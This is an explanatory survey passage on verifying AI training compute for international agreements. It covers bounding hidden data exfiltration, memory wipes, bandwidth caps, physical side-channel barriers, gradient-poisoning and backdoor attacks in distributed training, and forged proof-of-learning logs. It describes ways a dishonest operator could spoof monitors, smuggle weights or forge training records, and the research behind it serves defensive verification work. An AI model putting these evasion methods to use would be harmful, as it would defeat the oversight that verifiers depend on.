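*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, applies the same idea to undeclared work. The verifier records commitments to all the encrypted traffic and occasionally picks an output at random. The prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts that output well. A token predicted with 99% probability leaves about 0.014 bits unexplained, while one predicted with 0.1% probability leaves about 10 bits. The total number of unexplained bits limits how much of an undeclared job's results the answers could have carried.

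To keep the data confidential, the prover could do the recomputation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier could do it inside one that the prover controls, or the prover could supply a zero-knowledge proof. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no measurements.

No such limit would stop undeclared work whose result is very short, such as a month of secret computation that might end in a single yes or no. To rule out such work, the verifier has to check what the machines are doing as well as what they send.

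### Filling the memory

A node cannot hold an undeclared model if its memory is full of something else. Suppose a node has 1,000 gigabytes of memory and the verifier tells the prover to fill it with random numbers. A prover that secretly kept a 100-gigabyte model could store only 90% of the numbers. If the verifier asked for the contents of 50 random locations, the prover would have all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

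The prover might fetch a missing number from another machine, so the verifier sets a deadline for each reply. Reading a number from a server's main memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, and fetching it over a network takes longer. The verifier could also use timed challenges during normal operation, asking for random pieces of the declared model to confirm that it is in memory. However, Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a verifier on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's by timing. Until someone demonstrates this, the operator would have to disconnect the machines during the test or fill the memory of all of them at the same time.

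Amodo has begun testing how long a memory wipe takes. Sending enough random numbers to fill a whole rack's memory and disks, which hold about 500 terabytes, would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. Amodo's method instead generates the numbers on the node from a short seed. A cheating prover could then keep only the seed and recompute each number when the verifier asked for it. To prevent this, the node calculates each number by hashing several earlier ones, so recomputing one number requires recomputing many others first.

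In Amodo's tests, the verifier allows one millisecond for a reply. The server's main processor can compute about 41,000 hashes in that time, but recomputing a missing number takes at least 65,536. This margin is thin, because a prover with a hidden chip that hashed more than 1.6 times as fast could meet the deadline.

The first trial used a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey estimates from tests on H200 hardware that wiping one of NVIDIA's newer GB200 servers would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks. Doing this once a day would take up about 3% of the server's working time.

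The disks take much longer to fill. Amodo took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill a one-terabyte drive, writing at an average of 160 megabytes a second, far below the advertised 4,000. At that speed, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk would take about 24 hours. This estimate extrapolates from a single drive, and writing to several at once might be much faster.

A wipe cannot overwrite the software that carries it out. samdorey expects the memory left unwiped to total less than one gigabyte, which could hold a model with about a billion parameters but not a leading one. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it. A wipe also cannot reach a hidden drive that the prover never declared, so inspectors would still have to open some of the servers. If the wipe reaches everything, it ends any undeclared training run, because the prover has nowhere to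 save the run's progress.

### Limiting the links between chips

Large-scale training needs much more communication between chips than running a finished model does. During training, many nodes work on copies of the same model. After each step, they must combine their gradients, the changes each copy has calculated for the weights.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compare the bandwidth needed for training and for answering users, using DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each copy of the model sends about 1.3 terabytes and receives the same amount in each training step, which totals roughly 270 gigabytes a second if a step takes ten seconds. A group of 72 GPUs answering users' requests needs only about 1.4 megabytes a second, because it exchanges only text with the outside. A cap between these two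 rates would leave service to users almost unaffected but make large-scale training impractically slow.

They tested this on two nodes with two A100 accelerators each:

| Work | Traffic between or into the nodes |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
| Training with DiLoCo | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second |
| Generating images | Up to 0.7 megabytes a second |
| Generating text | About 0.01 megabytes a second |

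The proposed limit is one megabyte a second. Honest operators would exceed it briefly when loading a model onto the machines, so the rules would need an exception for that.

DiLoCo is a training method designed to need little communication. Each node trained alone for 500 steps before the nodes combined their results, which cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The bursts of traffic still stood out clearly. Under a hard cap of one megabyte a second, sending 100 gigabytes would have taken about 28 hours. The standard run moved its 10 terabytes in roughly an hour and a half, so the cap would have slowed even DiLoCo about 20-fold.

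However, a training method that needed 20 times less communication than this would fit under the cap, and researchers are trying to reduce communication further. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, which looks more like normal use because the model spends most of its training time generating answers. Nor did they test LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of the weights. A cap on communication between groups also would not prevent training inside a group, and a modern rack holds 72 GPUs.

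The test's monitor was a program on the prover's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". A real limit would have to be in hardware that the prover could not alter or bypass. Slower cables would be one option, and Amodo has prototyped a version that uses network cards with their own processors.

### Relying on physical limits

Taps and caps are useful only if data cannot get around them. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) argues that a verifier can assume very little about what a leading state's hackers can do, except that they must obey the laws of physics. The proposal therefore relies mainly on physical barriers that limit how fast data can leave by any hidden route, and it does not require trusting the accelerators.

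The limit comes from the Shannon–Hartley theorem. A channel that uses a range of frequencies B, with signal strength S and noise strength N, can carry at most

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

bits a second. With a range of one gigahertz and a signal as strong as the noise, the maximum is a billion bits a second. If the signal is 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, the maximum falls to about 1,000.

The verifier can make hidden signals harder to receive by weakening them and adding noise. Metal enclosures around groups of racks, filters on the power lines and gaps in the cooling system would block most of these signals, whether sent by radio, electricity or sound. Transmitters controlled by the verifier would add random noise. Unlike the prover, the verifier knows exactly what noise is being added, so it can subtract that noise from its own measurements and search for any faint signal that remains.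 Inspectors would take some servers apart to look for hidden transmitters.

MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking ten racks apart could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

The proposal does not try to stop every leak. At 5,000 bits a second, a single leak would take more than three years to smuggle out a model with 70 billion parameters. But a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would have almost 350 groups of eight racks. If every group leaked a different part of the model at that rate, the whole model would be out in about four days. The prover would have to hide a transmitter in every group, which would make discovery much more likely, but the verifier should still limit leakage across the whole site as well as from each group.

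The estimate of what these barriers can achieve comes from three weeks of reading, and nobody has built or attacked the full set. The cost estimate is also provisional, because the author could not determine the price of mass-produced power filters, which are probably the largest expense. The author is also unsure whether inspectors would find a transmitter a state had hidden in an ordinary component. The other methods have had little adversarial testing either. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried one simple evasion, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested only attacks they had designed themselves.

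It is also unclear how low the limit on hidden bandwidth needs to be. MIRI considers a few thousand bits a second useless for ordinary training across many machines and nearly useless for running a large model across them. Better training methods could make such training practical at that rate, and a job that fits inside one enclosure needs a hidden link only to send out its result. Cankaya says the most important unknown in deciding whether outside taps are enough is what undeclared work remains possible at a given hidden bandwidth.

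## What altered machines can do in a training cluster

A large training run combines the work of thousands of nodes at every step, so one altered node can affect the model even if all the others compute correctly. The cluster's owner wants to find that node, but an outside verifier also has to consider that the owner may be dishonest.

### One bad value in an average

Copies of the model train on different data. At each step, the nodes average their gradients (the proposed changes to the weights), and every copy applies the same average.

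Suppose four nodes each calculate the change to a single model weight. Three are honest and get 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 9. The fourth can make the average −5 by sending −29, which brings the total to −20. It could produce any other average in the same way. In 2017, Peva Blanchard and three co-authors proved that one such node can dictate the result of any fixed weighted average that includes it, so counting some nodes more heavily than others does not help.

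Training assumes that every node sends its true gradient, but an altered node can send a false one. To set an average exactly, the attacker needs control of one node and knowledge of what the others sent, which the node may receive in the normal course of its work. In ring all-reduce, a common method, nodes pass running totals around a ring. Each node is the last to add its values for one part of the gradient, so it receives everyone else's total for that part and sends out the final one. In a ring of four, an altered node could set a quarter of the averages exactly. In a ring of 1,000, it could set only 0.1% of them exactly, though it could still distort the rest.

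### Robust averaging and its limits

One defence is to replace the average with a rule that extreme values cannot dominate. The median of 2, 3, 4 and −29 is 2.5, which is close to the honest machines' average of 3. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, also gives 2.5. Krum, the rule Blanchard and his co-authors proposed, picks the gradient closest to its neighbours.

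But the altered node could send 2 instead of −29, which would do the same damage, since the median would still be 2.5, and would look like an honest node's value. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) explains that most leading aggregation rules only keep the error within the largest deviation among the honest gradients. ("Byzantine" nodes are ones that may behave in any way.) Honest gradients vary a lot because each comes from different data, so an attacker can still cause a large error within that limit.

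Small errors matter when they all point the same way. Ten thousand random errors of size 1 typically add up to only about 100 because they mostly cancel, while ten thousand errors of size 0.1 in the same direction add up to 1,000. In 2019, Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg used small, consistent changes to get past several robust aggregation rules. Controlling a fifth of the nodes, they could cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50% or plant backdoors that left accuracy intact.

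Small deviations can add up to even more in a large model. An error of 0.001 in each of a billion weights is hard to notice in any one weight, but the total distance is 0.001 × √1,000,000,000, or about 32. Rules that limit this total used to be too slow for large networks. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a faster one, whose running time grows almost in proportion to the amount of data. In experiments it neutralised many existing attacks and barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack.

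There is still little evidence for language models. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) tests a defence on models with about 0.5 billion and 1.2 billion parameters, which learned to sort news articles and questions by topic. This is very different from pre-training a model hundreds of times larger. Discarding outliers can also discard useful information. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) notes that when AI agents exchange internal states, an honest agent may stand out because it saw something the others did not. A node could similarly stand out because its share of the data is in a rare language.

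Much of this research assumes that the participants keep their data private, so nobody else can repeat their work. But the owner of a single cluster knows which data each node received, and can give the same data to a second node and compare the two gradients. If the software fixes the order of the arithmetic, two healthy nodes of the same type will produce identical gradients.

### How often honest machines get it wrong

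Nodes also send wrong gradients by accident. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two reports from 2024. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100 accelerators and attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. At Meta's rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have an interruption from silent data corruption about every day and a half. This extrapolates from older hardware, and Meta's figure includes only errors that someone noticed.

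Ma and colleagues obtained 15 faulty nodes that a cloud company had removed from service. They paired each with a healthy node and trained the same model on both, using software that made all healthy nodes produce identical results, down to the last bit, so any difference came from the fault. The largest error was 5.1% of the size of the true gradient, and on 12 of the 15 nodes the error never reached 2%.

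The training loss, the measure of error that developers watch during a run, was nearly identical on the faulty and healthy nodes, but the weights on the faulty nodes drifted steadily away from those on the healthy ones. The drift was about equally fast on most faulty nodes, however often they made errors, which suggests that a few small errors are enough to make the weights diverge. The models trained on faulty nodes were usually about as good as those trained on healthy ones. But when one faulty node fine-tuned a model to answer reading questions, the loss jumped near the end and accuracy fell to zero, compared with 91% on a healthy node.

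Operators test for such nodes before using them. Ma and colleagues describe stress tests of the processors and the links between them, followed by a short training run whose correct results the operator already knows. The operator repeats the tests when a customer returns a node. Nodes can't be retested this way during a run that occupies them for months, and some of the 15 nodes became faulty after passing their tests.

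Checking during the run is therefore more useful. Ma and colleagues tried adding checksums to the matrix multiplications, but these did not detect the errors reliably. They suggest using a spare node to repeat a different node's work at each step. One spare shared among 1,000 nodes would check each of them once every 1,000 steps and add about 0.1% to the hardware. It would quickly catch a node that made errors constantly but would probably miss one that made a single error.

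Two newer methods try to stop the harmful errors without repeating everything. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for suspicious updates and repeat the latest step when they find one. They tested this on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, injected faults into two models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer. Among errors in the forward pass (the calculation of the model's answer), the lasting ones came from the part that calculates how strongly each word relates to the others. Their method repeats that part and monitors the rest, which adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. Both methods are designed for accidental errors, so a saboteur who knew which errors they look for could cause different ones.

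### Fault or sabotage?

When a node sends a wrong gradient, the error alone rarely reveals the cause. Altenbernd and colleagues note that silent corruption can look like harmless rounding noise. Exact replay can rule out rounding, but a worn circuit and a trojan may still produce the same record.

Faults can disappear under inspection, as a trojan's designer would want. In a study by Ma and colleagues, one node computed correctly for 450 steps before its first error. Another had errors at every step when the researchers compared results once per step, but very few when they compared results after each part of the calculation. The extra comparisons reduced the load on the chip, and some defects appear only under heavy load.

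A pattern in the errors would be stronger evidence of sabotage. A worn circuit is unlikely to fail mainly on text about one subject, or to push the model toward a saboteur's goal for thousands of steps. However, many errors are needed to establish such a pattern, and a careful saboteur would cause few.

The total number of errors is also weak evidence. If a cluster normally has six detected faults in 54 days, and they occur independently, it will have nine or more about 15% of the time. A saboteur could add three without attracting much attention. Twelve or more would occur by chance only 2% of the time, so an agreement could require an explanation for totals above roughly that number.

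An owner can repair the damage without knowing the cause by removing the node and repeating the affected steps from a saved copy of the model. The cause matters when someone must decide whether to impose a penalty, and the node is then evidence. But operators usually repair faulty nodes, and those in Ma and colleagues' study were due to go back into service afterwards. An agreement between states should require the prover to keep such nodes for examination, even though no laboratory can yet rule out a trojan in an accelerator.

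### Checking a whole run from saved checkpoints

None of this helps a verifier who doubts the owner, because the owner could run a robust averaging rule on false gradients or skip it altogether. The verifier needs evidence about the run as a whole. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to collect it. (Chinchilla was a large language model from 2022.)

In Shavit's scheme, firmware on each accelerator pauses at random moments, hashes the part of the model in the chip's memory and stores the hash. The moments are random because a prover that knew them in advance could swap in other weights just before. The prover also keeps a transcript of every run, with the settings, the data in order and regular saved copies of the whole model, called checkpoints. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. For each hash,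 the prover must supply a transcript that leads to the hashed weights. The verifier then replays a few segments of the transcript, each from one checkpoint to the next, on machines that both sides trust.

Smaller forbidden runs require many more inspections to detect. Shavit considers an owner with 100,000 H100s, each storing a hash every ten days on average, and a verifier who wants a 90% chance of detecting a violation within a month of its end. Inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year to detect runs above roughly 10²⁵ operations, and about 24,000 to detect a run the size of GPT-3's, which is about 30 times smaller. Monitoring ten million faster chips worldwide for runs of 10²⁵ operations would take about 230 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Inspection at these rates guarantees detection only of runs that are at least twice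 the limit.

Shavit acknowledged that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat the firmware, and relied on inspectors to notice the damage. The memory attacks disclosed since December 2024 make relying on inspectors less safe. If an accelerator cannot prove what firmware it runs, Shavit would have the server's processor manage the logging, but these attacks extract such a processor's keys through its memory slots without opening the processor.

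Shavit also left open the problem of how to check transcripts. A prover under a treaty knows the true transcript and might produce a convincing false one, even if doing so took more compute than the original run.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Shavit's replay step comes from proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) for a different purpose, to let a developer prove that it had trained a model and not stolen it. The developer logs checkpoints and the data used between them. A verifier replays some of the steps and accepts the log if the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones. Jia and colleagues argued that a thief with only the finished model would have to do at least as much work as the original training to produce a log that passed.

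Two papers soon contradicted that claim. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described forgeries that took less computation, though they worked only with some of the verifier's settings. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) described two that did not have this limitation. Both assume that the forger has stolen the finished weights and knows the verifier's rules.

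The first forgery exploits a fixed tolerance. Suppose the verifier accepts errors of up to 0.008, and an attacker who did no training writes a false log in which one weight moves from 0 to 1 in 250 steps of 0.004. The log lists an extremely small learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights. When the verifier replays a step, the weight hardly moves, and the result passes because it is only about 0.004 from the next recorded value. On two image classifiers, this forgery passed even when the verifier replayed every step.

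The other forgery exploits the verifier's predictable choice of which steps to check. To save work, Jia and colleagues replayed only the steps with the largest changes in each pass through the data, because they expected a false log to contain sudden jumps. A forger can perform a few genuine steps with large changes and invent the rest, so that the verifier replays only the genuine ones.

Both failures have partial remedies. The verifier can compare the error with the distance the weights are supposed to have moved. In the example, an error of 0.004 in a movement of 0.004 is 100%, which rounding alone would not cause. Fang and colleagues found that such a tolerance stopped all the forgeries known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop new ones. The verifier can also wait until the prover has committed to its log and then choose steps to check at random, which makes the second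 forgery much riskier.

A prover might also do real training but lie about the data, for example by replacing copyrighted text in the log with other text that produces nearly the same gradient. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that the errors from such forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than those from honest replays, so a tight tolerance would expose them. The team suspects, but has not proved, that finding valid data with exactly the same gradient is computationally infeasible.

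### Replay on a different chip

Requiring an exact match would remove the tolerance that these forgeries exploit. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) achieved exact matches across three types of NVIDIA GPU. The trainer computes with extra digits and rounds after each layer, which removes most of the differences between chips. Occasionally, two chips' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If they round to whole numbers, for instance, 2.501 becomes 3 but 2.499 becomes 2. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded the values near a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices.

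The method gave identical weights throughout the training of an image classifier with 23 million parameters and the fine-tuning of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding record for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, less than a hundredth of the space needed to save the weights in the original proof-of-learning scheme. A dishonest trainer could falsify the record, but this would give it limited influence because an honest auditor needed to copy only 20 to 25 rounding choices per step. The method has not covered training spread over many machines and, like Verde, would be a bigger burden for large developers because they use shorter number formats.

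*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tolerance but applies it to gradients. At the end of each replayed interval, the verifier calculates one gradient from the prover's weights and another from its own, then compares the spread of differences between them with the spread among honest chips. It uses the whole spread because a single total distance can hide a large change to a few weights.

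Researchers attacked their own training runs by adding a small push toward chosen wrong answers. In one experiment with an image classifier, they altered 100 steps of a 10,000-step run for each of ten targets. All ten attacks succeeded, while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. Ordinary tests of the finished model would probably have missed the change.

Further tests limited the attacker to changes that would pass a replay check. For a language model with 4 billion parameters, a check based on the distance between weights stopped every attack when it covered one step at a time. When it covered 2,000 steps at a time, it needed a looser tolerance, which let every attack succeed. The gradient check stopped all attacks in both cases. Repeating 5% of the run on five verifiers' machines added 14.3% to the total computation.

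The results are promising, but the overhead was measured while training only 25 million of the model's parameters. The method detects only changes that show up in the gradients, and the committee of verifiers has access to the prover's data. The highest false alarm rate when conditions changed was 1.1%, which would mean about three in 300 replays.

Statistical tests that take less compute than replay can help choose what to replay. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes tests quick enough to run on every segment. Srivastava and colleagues object that its method assumes a model briefly memorises the data it has just seen, which may not always be true. *ReplayAudit* (2026) sorts steps into groups using measurements recorded during training, then draws random samples from each group. This keeps some of the benefit of looking for suspicious steps without making it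 predictable which steps will be replayed.

Statistical checks cannot replace replay, however. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) fabricated training records by copying measurements from genuine runs, and none of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish these from honest records. Replaying random segments caught the fabricated records at about the rate the sampling formula predicts. The models they used had at most 500,000 parameters.

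### What 300 replayed steps would establish

For example, a prover trains a model with 405 billion parameters in 100,000 steps and commits to all its checkpoints. The verifier then picks 300 steps at random and replays them, and every replay matches exactly. By the sampling formula, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the steps (1,000) were false.

To replay a step, the verifier must load the model's training state from just before that step. This state includes the weights and, with common training methods, two running averages of past gradients for each weight. At four bytes for each of the three numbers, the state takes up 4.9 terabytes. The verifier also needs the step's data, the random seeds and the other settings that exact replay requires. The data is small by comparison, since 16 million tokens fit in about 64 megabytes.

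Loading 300 checkpoints over a 400-gigabit link would take about eight hours. If each step originally took ten seconds on 16,000 accelerators, repeating 300 of them would occupy 100 similar accelerators for five and a half days, which is little compute compared with the original run. The prover would have the larger burden, since it would have to save 4.9 terabytes every ten seconds.

The prover could save checkpoints less often, but the verifier would then have to replay everything from one checkpoint to the next. The table shows the effect if the verifier always replays 300 segments and the prover falsified ten steps in ten different segments:

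| Checkpoint saved every | Storage for the whole run | Share of the run replayed | Chance of catching the ten false steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 490 petabytes | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10 steps | 49 petabytes | 3% | 26% |
| 100 steps | 4.9 petabytes | 30% | 97% |

If the ten false steps are consecutive and within one segment, the chances in the last two rows fall to 3% and 30%. A verifier could also replay three segments of 100 steps each. That is still 300 steps but only three samples, so if 1% of the segments were false, the verifier would catch one about 3% of the time instead of 95%.

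Nguyen and colleagues reduce checkpoint storage by having the prover commit to its checkpoints after each pass through the data. The verifier then samples checkpoints from that pass, and the prover deletes the others. If the prover knows how many samples the verifier will draw in total, it can cheat without being caught after the last one, so the verifier should keep sampling until training ends.

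Replaying 300 randomly chosen steps would probably miss an attack that altered only a few, and those few could matter. Su and colleagues needed 100 altered steps to change one answer in a much shorter run. If 100 were also enough here, 300 single-step replays would catch the attack only 26% of the time. Later training can undo earlier manipulation, so changes near the end are the most likely to survive. The verifier should replay all of the last few hundred steps and a random sample of the rest.

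An exact match is especially valuable in a large cluster because averaging dilutes each node's errors. If one node in 1,000 sends a gradient that is 5% wrong, the average changes by roughly 0.005%, which is within any practical tolerance. Replaying a single step exactly would reveal a node that alters every step.

Exact replay shows that a record is unaltered and reproducible, but not that the claimed training produced it, as *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) points out in examining records of reinforcement learning. A prover could train a forbidden model and present the flawless transcript of a permitted one. The verifier therefore needs evidence that ties the transcript to the machines, such as Shavit's hashes from the chips' memory or a network tap's record of the traffic. *Training Witnesses* (2026) combines sampled replay with attestation and also checks that the final model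 belongs to the recorded run.

### Training in loosely linked islands

With DiLoCo, developers can also divide a run among separate groups of machines, called islands. If eight islands combine their results every 500 steps, a run of 100,000 steps has 200 rounds. Each island contributes one update per round, for a total of 1,600 updates.

A verifier could log all 1,600 updates that pass between islands, while logging the constant traffic inside a single large cluster would be impractical. Each update also comes from an identifiable island, so a wrong one can be traced to its source. If the islands belong to different companies or states, they could replay each other's work.

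Each update is the result of 500 steps, and replaying 300 updates would take 19% of the computation of the whole run. The islands could save checkpoints within each round to allow shorter replays. Each checkpoint would have to include the island's running averages of past gradients, which the island keeps from one round to the next.

Robust averaging becomes harder because one altered island supplies an eighth of the average, compared with a thousandth for one node in 1,000. Honest islands also drift apart during 500 separate steps, which makes a deliberate deviation harder to detect. The low traffic that makes declared islands easy to log would make an undeclared island harder to find. For a run that the prover declares and all sides can record, islands would probably make audits simpler but would not reduce the resources they require. These conclusions follow from how the method works and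 still need testing on a real run.
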